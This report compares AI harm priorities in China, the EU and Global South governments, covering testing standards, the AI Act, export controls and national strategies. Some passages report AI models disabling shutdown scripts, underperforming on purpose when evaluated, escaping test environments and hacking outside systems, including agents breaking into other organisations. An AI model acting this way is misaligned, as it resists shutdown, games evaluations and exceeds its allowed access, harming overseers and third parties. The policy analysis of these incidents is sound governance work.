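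The test is designed so that a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all. Besides 500 questions that the model should refuse, the company needs another 500 that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Regulators also have to find the answers acceptable.

The list also includes many harms that a European regulator would recognise. Each discrimination risk gets as many questions as each subversion risk, and companies need people's consent to train models on their personal information. These provisions protect people from companies and other users, but they don't limit what the Chinese government may do with AI.

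None of the 31 risks covers models that help people make weapons or that escape their operators' control. A chatbot that gave out a recipe for nerve gas might fail the assessment under the catch-all entry for "other content prohibited by laws". But companies don't have to measure how much their models would help someone make nerve gas, so a model could pass and still give dangerous help.

The standard is officially a recommendation, but companies can't easily ignore it, because officials use it when they handle filings and the Interim Measures behind it are binding. CSET's editors doubt that officials can enforce its stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A chatbot can also pass even if one answer in ten is unacceptable, which is fairly lenient for a government that worries about single rumours.

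Separate binding rules on labelling took effect in September 2025. Companies must label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata, and online platforms must flag material they suspect came from AI. These rules address fraud and rumours, which officials in almost any country would recognise as harms. The labels also help the authorities trace where content came from.

### Extreme risks in official texts

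National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which is responsible for the testing standard, also wrote China's main official text on extreme risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It released Version 1.0 in September 2024 and has published a new version every September since. Zhang and colleagues report that the Framework covers the loss of human control and catastrophic misuse, including biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.

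Version 2.0 of the Framework, released in 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It also dealt with the misuse of open-source models. Once a developer publishes such a model, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing official concern about both dangers. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

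The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more specific. It describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed someone was evaluating them, and models that broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely resembles the OpenAI escape in July 2026. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its development could outrun people's ability to predict and control it. One of the Framework's principles is that AI must always remain under human control.

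The Framework also suggests how TC260 ranks these dangers against other goals. The committee calls innovation and development the "first task" of AI governance, and risk prevention its starting point and purpose. Its list of supply-chain risks includes "certain countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips and software. American chip controls therefore appear in the same list of *anquan* risks as models that resist shutdown. The Chinese term covers both because both threaten the country's AI, but few Western engineers would call a chip shortage an AI safety problem.

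China has also added AI to its planning for national emergencies. In February 2025 the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan that listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas needing "mass monitoring and prevention". In April President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China should build systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. In September TC260 issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI, which sorts incidents into ten kinds and four levels of severity. The guide follows the four stages China uses for natural disasters and epidemics: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery.

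Zhang and colleagues define AI catastrophes as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they conclude from the plan that Chinese authorities are seriously considering them. The other entries on the list support this interpretation. But the entry on AI is only a few words long and uses the term *anquan* (safety or security), so it might also cover a fake video that sets off a panic.

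Hardly any of this binds AI developers. The emergency plan is for government bodies, and the guide to AI emergencies is advisory. The Cybersecurity Law is binding, but the language on monitoring and assessing AI risks added in its October 2025 revision is general. In a state television interview that the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 carried as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described the Framework as guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick when supervising companies. A company might therefore face consequences for ignoring the Framework, but no law specifies when or how severe they would be.

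### The message abroad

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, one day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The Initiative declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. In it, China opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to disrupt the supply of AI. TC260 repeats this complaint almost word for word in its 2026 list of risks. The Initiative also calls for human control over AI and supports United Nations (UN) discussions about an international institution to govern it.

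In July 2025, a few months after signing the Paris AI summit declaration, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for cooperation and proposes helping developing countries with computing infrastructure and skills. It also covers risk assessment and sharing information about threats, but gives them less space than development.

Ambassador Jia Guide summarized the message in Geneva on 6 July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he called for inclusive and secure AI, with the UN as the main channel and a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". He didn't name the United States, but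 its government is trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI instead of Chinese. Ten days later, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai.

Chinese diplomats have self-interested reasons to say all this. If access to AI is a right, then American chip controls violate it, and China is a victim along with much poorer countries. Chinese companies also gain customers when governments feel free to buy from them. At the UN, China can count on support from many developing countries, and the United States can't exclude it as it can from a group of allies. These motives don't make the complaint false, since a country without chips or engineers is still worse off.

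### Beijing's own export limits

Two days after Jia's speech, news broke that Beijing was considering restrictions of its own. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China.

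The government published a formal proposal on 16 October, covering 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), the proposal would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for national defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or with certain world-leading capabilities. At least two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed that size. The public could comment until 15 November.

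The commerce ministry gave safety as a reason for the measures, saying they would prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control". It also mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

But the exemptions fit a fear of losing technology better than a fear of misuse. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public would remain free to export. Foreign criminals would therefore keep access to capable models, while foreign competitors would find it harder to obtain and study the newest ones. The proposal can be partly defended on safety grounds, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut users off, which it can't do once someone has downloaded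 the model. But the proposal would control only exports, so a company could release the same model inside China without testing whether it helps people make weapons.

The proposal also fits poorly with the Global AI Governance Initiative. China now claims the right to withhold advanced AI on grounds of national security, the same justification the United States gives for its chip controls. Chinese officials could answer that they are leaving most AI technologies freely exportable, and that Washington restricted exports first. The exemptions for apps and open-source models do spare most users in developing countries.

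### Does Beijing take catastrophic risk seriously?

The case that it does begins with the Framework and Xi's statements. Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety at the 2026 Shanghai conference groundbreaking, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Senior scientists including Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan signed an international statement in 2024 calling on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Triolo also describes a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that evaluate advanced models. One government-affiliated institute tested fifteen Chinese coding models and rated two of them high risk, partly out of concern that amateurs could use such models to write complete attack programs.

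An opinion article, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), goes further and argues that the major powers are converging on a short list of extreme dangers. As one example, it says that a risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, requires tests for extreme risks before release. This overstates the case, because Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as a voluntary model for developers. It contains "red lines" for biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they are not legally binding.

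The sceptics look at what officials and companies do. Graylin found that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on politically sensitive content. He also found that most leading laboratories treat safety as complying with the rules and give loss of control very low priority. Several people told him that American chip controls make this worse, because laboratories short of computing power use less of it for safety tests. This may be true, but the argument also suits anyone who wants the controls lifted.

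Enforcement is weak even by official accounts. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing of models' safeguards was still missing and urgently needed (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills for such tests, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' models before release. It also develops its own models. Seventeen leading Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results.

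Economic growth competes with these concerns. According to Graylin, the central authorities judge regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. An official who kept a dangerous model off the market would therefore do worse on jobs, business growth and innovation, and would gain nothing obvious on social stability unless the danger had already become public.

Some sceptics think the talk of catastrophe is mainly diplomacy. It makes China look responsible, gives it a part in writing international standards, and might help its companies get off American sanctions lists. Graylin thinks they are right about the motive, but that cooperation could still be useful if it gives each side something it can verify. But diplomacy can't be the whole explanation, because Xi also raised early warning and emergency response with the Politburo, a domestic audience, and the emergency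 plan is for Chinese officials.

The sceptics' strongest evidence is the gap between the two sets of rules. Beijing already makes China's leading developers prepare 50 questions on harm to the national image, and it could easily add questions about pathogens. Two years after the first Framework it still hasn't, which suggests that it ranks catastrophic misuse and loss of control well below political stability. The American federal government doesn't require tests for these risks either, so the same reasoning counts against Washington's claims to take them seriously.

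China's concern about extreme risks may be sincere even though it ranks them low. The binding rules date from 2023, when a chatbot could embarrass the party but couldn't do much to help anyone attack a power grid. Cyberattacks are now the extreme risk most likely to move up the ranking, because they also threaten the state. In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Graylin expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists than to ones about AI escaping human control. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures if a model proves dangerous. A binding rule to that effect would be much better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a fourth version of the Framework.

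## Which AI harms does the European Union put first?

Most of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, protects individuals from companies and public authorities that use AI to make decisions about them, and the heaviest fines are for practices that abuse individuals' rights. A small part of the Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk that these models help people build weapons, carry out major cyberattacks or escape human control. The United States and China have no such binding rule on extreme risks. In 2026, the EU postponed much of the protection for individuals, while the rules on dangerous models went ahead on time.

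### How the AI Act ranks harms

The European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024) sorts uses of AI by how badly they could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The worse the possible damage, the stricter the rules:

| Category | Examples | What the law demands | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions, making sexual images of real people without consent | Nobody may sell or use such systems | February 2025 (December 2026 for sexual images) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
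| High-risk uses | Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, border control | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | December 2027 (August 2028 for AI in regulated products) | €15 million or 3% |
| Uses that could deceive people | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games | Almost nothing | – | – |

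For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts.

The EU now prohibits ten AI practices. Most, such as predicting from personality alone that a person will commit a crime, give someone unfair power over individuals. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police can use live facial recognition to search for a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack if their national law permits it.

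The fines give a rough idea of how the EU ranks rights against catastrophes. An employer who uses AI to read employees' emotions can be fined up to 7% of turnover, while a developer that neglects the risk that its model could help terrorists make a pathogen can be fined at most 3%. But the comparison is imperfect because using a banned system is usually a deliberate act, and a poor risk assessment could be an honest mistake. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also make a developer withdraw a dangerous model, which might cost the company far more than a fine.

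### Software that screens job applicants

A company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants must first work out which of the Act's categories the software belongs to. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It exempts narrow procedural tasks, such as putting CVs into a standard format, but never software that profiles people. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is profiling, so the software is high-risk, even if a human makes the final choice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change what the software is for.

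Other features of the same product would fall into different categories. Software that judged applicants' emotions from a video interview would be illegal, because the Commission interprets the ban on emotion recognition at work as covering recruitment. A chatbot that answered applicants' questions would only need a notice that it was AI, and a tool for booking interview rooms would face no special requirements.

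Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, and test its accuracy and security. It must also design the software so that a person can oversee it and override its decisions. To check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, however, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally stops it from processing. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets companies use such data if this is strictly necessary, other data won't do, and they delete it afterwards. Under these narrow conditions, lawmakers put non-discrimination ahead of privacy, though both are fundamental rights.

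The company selling the hiring software then checks that the software meets the requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. Among the high-risk uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The company then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the software in an EU database. It can then sell the software in all 27 member states. Employers who buy it must assign a competent person to oversee it and tell applicants that they use it. Public employers must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it.

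National authorities can demand the company's records later and order it to fix or withdraw the software. But a company that assesses its own product has a reason to be lenient. Having an outside examiner check every hiring tool in Europe would be expensive. Applicants can already sue employers under older discrimination laws, but few are likely to try because they rarely find out why the software rejected them.

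The Act also doesn't specify how large a gap between the success rates of men and women is acceptable. European standards bodies are supposed to turn its general requirements into technical tests, but they are late. Until they finish, inspectors have no agreed way to judge whether a gap is too large.

### Models with systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were negotiating, and they added separate duties for the developers of such models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

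The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

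The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, which includes making it much easier for people to obtain or use such weapons.
- Cyber offence, or enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example against power grids and other critical infrastructure.
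- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show by other means that it meets the mandatory duties behind it. Companies that sign set their own measurable levels of unacceptable risk and justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The Code has no common threshold like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, so two companies could both promise to prevent loss of control and stop at different levels of risk.

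### Two definitions of harm in one law

The AI Act therefore defines harm in two ways. It classifies hiring software by its purpose and its possible effects on the people it evaluates, so even a simple program from a tiny firm can be high-risk. It classifies a model as having systemic risk based on the model's capabilities, regardless of how buyers use it, and the risk in this case is to society as a whole.

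The same product can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an employer's screening software runs on an OpenAI model. A national inspector could find that the software marks down women, even though the AI Office is satisfied that the model gives no real help to terrorists. Another model might rank job applicants fairly and still be able to help terrorists.

Both parts of the law cover manipulation, but the term means something different in each. The Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people into decisions likely to cause significant harm, so an app that tricked a few pensioners out of their savings could be illegal. That case would be far too small for the Code, which covers manipulation that endangers whole populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

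The two definitions overlap, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the Code's four risks. But rights come after weapons and loss of control in this part of the law, because the Code makes companies assess the four risks every time, while they have to assess a threat to rights only if they identify it as a systemic risk themselves.

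### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus came into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The Omnibus delayed the rules for hiring software and other listed uses by 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year.

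Hiring software may be exempt for longer than that. If a company launches a system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it can keep selling new copies without ever meeting the requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also weakened employers' duty to teach their staff about AI. It exempted machinery from most of the Act and moved the AI requirements for machinery into separate rules. Companies whose image and text generators were already on sale got four more months to add machine-readable marks to the output.

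Other rules took effect on schedule on 2 August, when the Commission gained its powers to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers and chatbots had to start identifying themselves as AI. The Omnibus even added two prohibitions, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. A company that sells an ordinary image generator can also break the law if people can easily use it to make such material and it lacks adequate safeguards.

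Pressure to compete may have changed the EU's timetable, but it doesn't seem to have changed its harm ranking. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, still opposed a delay but stressed that the standards and authorities had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The National Law Review (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause on AI regulation. The list of high-risk uses still includes hiring, and most of the requirements are the same.

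The rules for models could go ahead because the AI Office and the Code of Practice were already in place. Lawmakers could also have applied the general requirements to hiring software first and added the standards later, but they decided that the cost to companies was too high and gave up at least 16 months of protection for job applicants to avoid it. They treated sexual images as much more urgent, a harm that is easier to see and that hardly any company would publicly defend.

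The EU has changed its timetable more than its ranking of harms, but the delay shows that it will give up some protection of rights to be more competitive. If it postponed again once the standards and authorities were ready, that would be much stronger evidence that the ranking had changed.

### What the EU tells other governments

The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) puts the danger to children first. Commission official Roberto Viola delivered the statement at the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva on behalf of the EU and all its member states. He spoke of "unprecedented risks and harms" to children's safety, development and rights, and called on other governments to act decisively. He then listed attacks on power grids, AI's consumption of energy and water, financial risks, and the threat to artists and journalists whose work AI companies use without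 paying enough for it.

He didn't mention loss of control or biological weapons, and he discussed biotechnology only as a benefit, through new proteins and drugs. He came closest to extreme risks when he said that recent developments in frontier AI showed the need to share information and prepare across borders. More surprisingly, he didn't mention discrimination either, although he described the EU's approach as grounded in human rights law.

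Viola's statement is weak evidence that the EU has stopped worrying about these harms. Viola was speaking to representatives of more than 170 countries, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Nearly all of them can support child safety. Even the White House's Michael Kratsios wanted laws to protect children. Discrimination is harder to raise because governments disagree about which groups deserve protection.

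The EU's actions on protecting children match its stated priorities. The day after the Dialogue ended, the Parliament and Council signed the Omnibus, which bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. On extreme risks, however, the EU does more at home than it tells other governments about.

### Military AI and the member states

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the exclusion is weak evidence of what Europeans fear. The Polish or French defence ministry may well share the Pentagon's worries about hostile military AI, but those worries would appear in national budgets and strategies. The exclusion also gives governments a reason to describe a surveillance system as a matter of national security. But the Act does apply when the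 police use the same system for ordinary crime.

Member states also rank the harms differently from one another. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies to protect, opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final law includes both binding rules and codes. Earlier that year Italy's privacy regulator had blocked ChatGPT for several weeks, and no other member state followed. In 2025 Hungary's parliament let the police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches, which seems contrary to the Act's aims.

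These differences matter because national authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses. The European Commission has reminded member states that enforcement depends on whether they appoint and fund those authorities properly. A job applicant's protection may therefore vary between countries even though the law is the same.

### The first investigations

The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August it has been able to demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can also inspect the premises of companies that sell AI systems built on their own models, but only inside the EU, which excludes the California sites where OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research.

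Staff numbers are another sign of the Commission's priorities. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that in June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. That is a large share for a subject that began as an addition to the Act, but the figures don't include the staff that national authorities need to check hiring software.

The AI Office's first big cases concern loss of control. OpenAI's agents escaped in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies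 monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

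The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. Its preamble calls on developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and they may have to notify the Commission about a model before they finish training it. Neither duty would make much sense if the Act didn't apply at all before release. However, the preamble, unlike the exemption, isn't binding.

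The Commission might also make a weaker argument, that the agents attacked real computers and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It is weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory. The Commission may have a better argument if either company was testing a model it had already released.

The difficulty is that the EU uses market access to control two harms that can arise at different times. Biased hiring software hurts nobody until an employer uses it, so checking it before sale is early enough, but an AI agent can escape and attack other companies before its developer has sold anything. If the companies' lawyers are right, the duty in EU law to prevent loss of control doesn't apply inside the laboratories where loss of control has already happened.

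## Which AI harms do governments in the Global South put first?

Most governments in the Global South put exclusion first. They fear that a few countries and companies will own AI and everyone else will have to pay to use it on terms they didn't help set. Their officials also raise disinformation, harm to children, biased systems and lost jobs, but usually after access. They seldom mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI, although their countries may struggle to cope with either.

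Most of the evidence for this ranking comes from speeches and strategies, so it better shows what governments say they prioritize than what they act on. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and its forty experts do not represent their governments.

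### How exclusion does harm

Missing out on AI can harm a country because countries compete with each other. A textile exporter, for example, can lose its customers to a foreign rival that uses AI to cut costs. AI also reaches countries that had no part in building it, where it may work badly or make them dependent on a foreign supplier.

The panel's figures show how few countries build AI. In 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15%, and all other countries together 10%. The 10% includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf, so most developing countries have almost none of this computing power. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

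The computing figures are based on where the machines are, so they are a poor guide to who uses them. A company in Nairobi, for example, can rent time on a cluster in Virginia. The gap in use is smaller but still large. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in July 2026 that 27% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15% in the Global South. He expected the Northern rate to be more than double the Southern rate within a year.

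A country that rents AI can use it only as long as the supplier is willing and able to provide it. A foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5, for example, could have done nothing when Anthropic switched the model off in June 2026. The United Nations panel says the ability to withdraw computing support brings "coercive power", and suggests that more regional development would reduce that power.

AI also excludes people by language, which can injure them directly. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test their models on only a small fraction of them. A patient with access to AI might be safer without it if it mistranslates medical terms. For example, machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

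The panel therefore counts access, infrastructure, skills and competent regulators as part of the AI divide. It also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. They have to live with rules and technical standards that other governments and companies wrote.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

Many of these governments set out their priorities at the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* are machine-made transcripts of the plenary sessions, so they are more reliable on the drift of a speech than on its exact wording. Six of the statements show how much the governments had in common:

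| Government | Main danger it described | What it wanted | What else worried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Gaps in capacity that keep the Global South out of AI governance | Closing those gaps first, and agreement through the UN | Misuse, and weak human oversight |
| Indonesia | An AI divide in connectivity, computing power, money and skills | Access to computing, local-language AI, voluntary financing | Children's safety online |
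| Kenya | Bearing the risks of technology it did not shape | Affordable computing, open data, a part in setting standards | AI in decisions that affect people's rights |
| Malawi | Having to accept unacceptable risks or be left behind | Investment in energy, computing power and skills | Transparency and fairness |
| Maldives | Permanent dependency, and worse services far from the capital | Long-term help with data, institutions and skills | Cybersecurity and accountability |
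| Pakistan | Benefits going to countries that already have AI, and risks to those that don't | Open models, shared computing, a global fund for AI | Lost jobs, biased systems, extraction of data |

The requests are similar, but the reasons differ. The Maldives has about half a million people on scattered islands, and its minister judged AI by whether a citizen on a remote island gets the same public services as one in the capital. He said AI was "not a race for prestige" for countries like his. India, which hosted February's AI summit, asked for more influence as well as help. Its minister wanted governments to make decisions about AI at the UN, and argued that the Global South could participate meaningfully only once it had the capacity.

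Kenya came closest to treating exclusion and safety as one problem. Its minister complained that most computing power is in a few countries and that many AI systems don't reflect African languages or conditions. If this continues, he said, countries in the Global South will suffer harms they did not create. He was also one of the few speakers from a developing country to ask for a common safety baseline across countries' rules.

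Nigeria's minister, Bosun Tijani, made the more practical argument on a panel the same day that people without decent internet connections can neither make good use of AI nor govern it. A government that can't see how people use a technology will struggle to regulate it, so in his view investment in infrastructure and training must accompany the rules.

Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". But Indonesia will also impose strict rules for a harm it cares about. In March 2025 its president signed a regulation that bars children under 16 from opening accounts on high-risk online platforms. The minister told the meeting that platforms had reportedly deactivated 5 million accounts in five months. The regulation covers online platforms in general rather than AI, but it suggests that a country's laws may not show which harms it ranks highest, because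 a government can order platforms to close accounts but can't produce data centres or ten thousand engineers by passing a law.

Speakers at the UN meeting also had a reason to emphasise exclusion, because the richer countries attending could supply money and computing power. Documents that governments write for their own citizens are therefore a useful check on these speeches.

### African strategies and the wish to catch up

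Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union. They also read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten countries and the Union, dating from 2023 to 2026. They classified the tone of each strategy as enthusiastic if it treated AI mainly as an opportunity, instrumental if it treated AI as a development tool that needs managing, and cautious if it called for restraint. They then graded how much attention each strategy paid to ethics, governance and risk:

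| Attention to safety | Cautious | Instrumental | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco | Nigeria | – |
| Medium-high | – | Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda | Ghana |
| Medium | South Africa | – | – |
| Low | – | Benin, Mauritania, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Senegal |

All thirteen strategies, from rich and poor countries with very different political systems, received the top grade for their emphasis on development. Nigeria connects AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. Iluobe and Selvan, who call this motive the "catch-up imperative", open with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Governments make the same case at home as in Geneva, so they are not emphasizing development only to attract donors.

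Only South Africa and Morocco take a cautious tone. South Africa's strategy calls for restraint, while most others call for speed, and its officials' speeches emphasise ethics and regulation more than most. But a cautious tone doesn't always mean close attention to risk. South Africa's strategy gets a lower safety grade than Nigeria's and Ethiopia's, whereas Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other country in the study.

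The grades need to be read with some care. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scores medium-high on safety, while its leaders' speeches score low. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can carry out, so the speeches may be a better guide to what Ethiopian leaders care about. The grades are also the judgements of two readers, who think African governments should pay more attention to safety. And the countries in the study are the continent's most active, since most African states have no AI strategy.

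When the strategies do discuss risk, they mostly cover disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. African politicians have already seen some of these harms. During Kenya's 2022 elections, doctored audio clips and automated social media accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions. The strategies cover much less of what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

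This last finding is only partly convincing, because the category combines very different fears. African ministers in Geneva talked constantly about dependence and concentrated power, but as problems of fairness and development, so a reader looking for discussions of safety could easily undercount them. Kenya's strategy covers the power of platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data by foreign companies. The finding is much more convincing for AI that escapes human control, which hardly any of these governments discuss.

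### Speaking as a bloc

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. Iluobe and Selvan rate it much like Kenya's, finding an instrumental tone, a strong emphasis on development and fairly high attention to safety. The strategy accepts the need for regulation but says little about the risks of more advanced systems. In 2025, 49 African countries joined the Union in adopting a declaration on AI in Kigali. Rwanda's minister made a commercial case for working together, saying that African start-ups struggle to expand when every market has different rules.

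The Group of 77 is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates at the UN, often together with China. Uruguay's representative spoke for it in Geneva and called AI "first and foremost a development issue". According to the UN transcript, she asked for permanent capacity-building programmes, new voluntary financing and technology transfer. She stressed the danger that AI would reinforce existing inequalities. She said governance could succeed only if all countries took part, including those that don't build AI.

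BRICS, a smaller group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, took a similar position a year earlier. In July 2025 its leaders, meeting in Rio de Janeiro, called for global AI governance with the UN at its core, including capacity-building for developing countries. Brazil's own national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

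These statements are weaker evidence than they look. More than a hundred governments can easily agree to ask for money, technology and a voice, because none of them has to give anything up. They would find it much harder to agree on which AI systems to ban.

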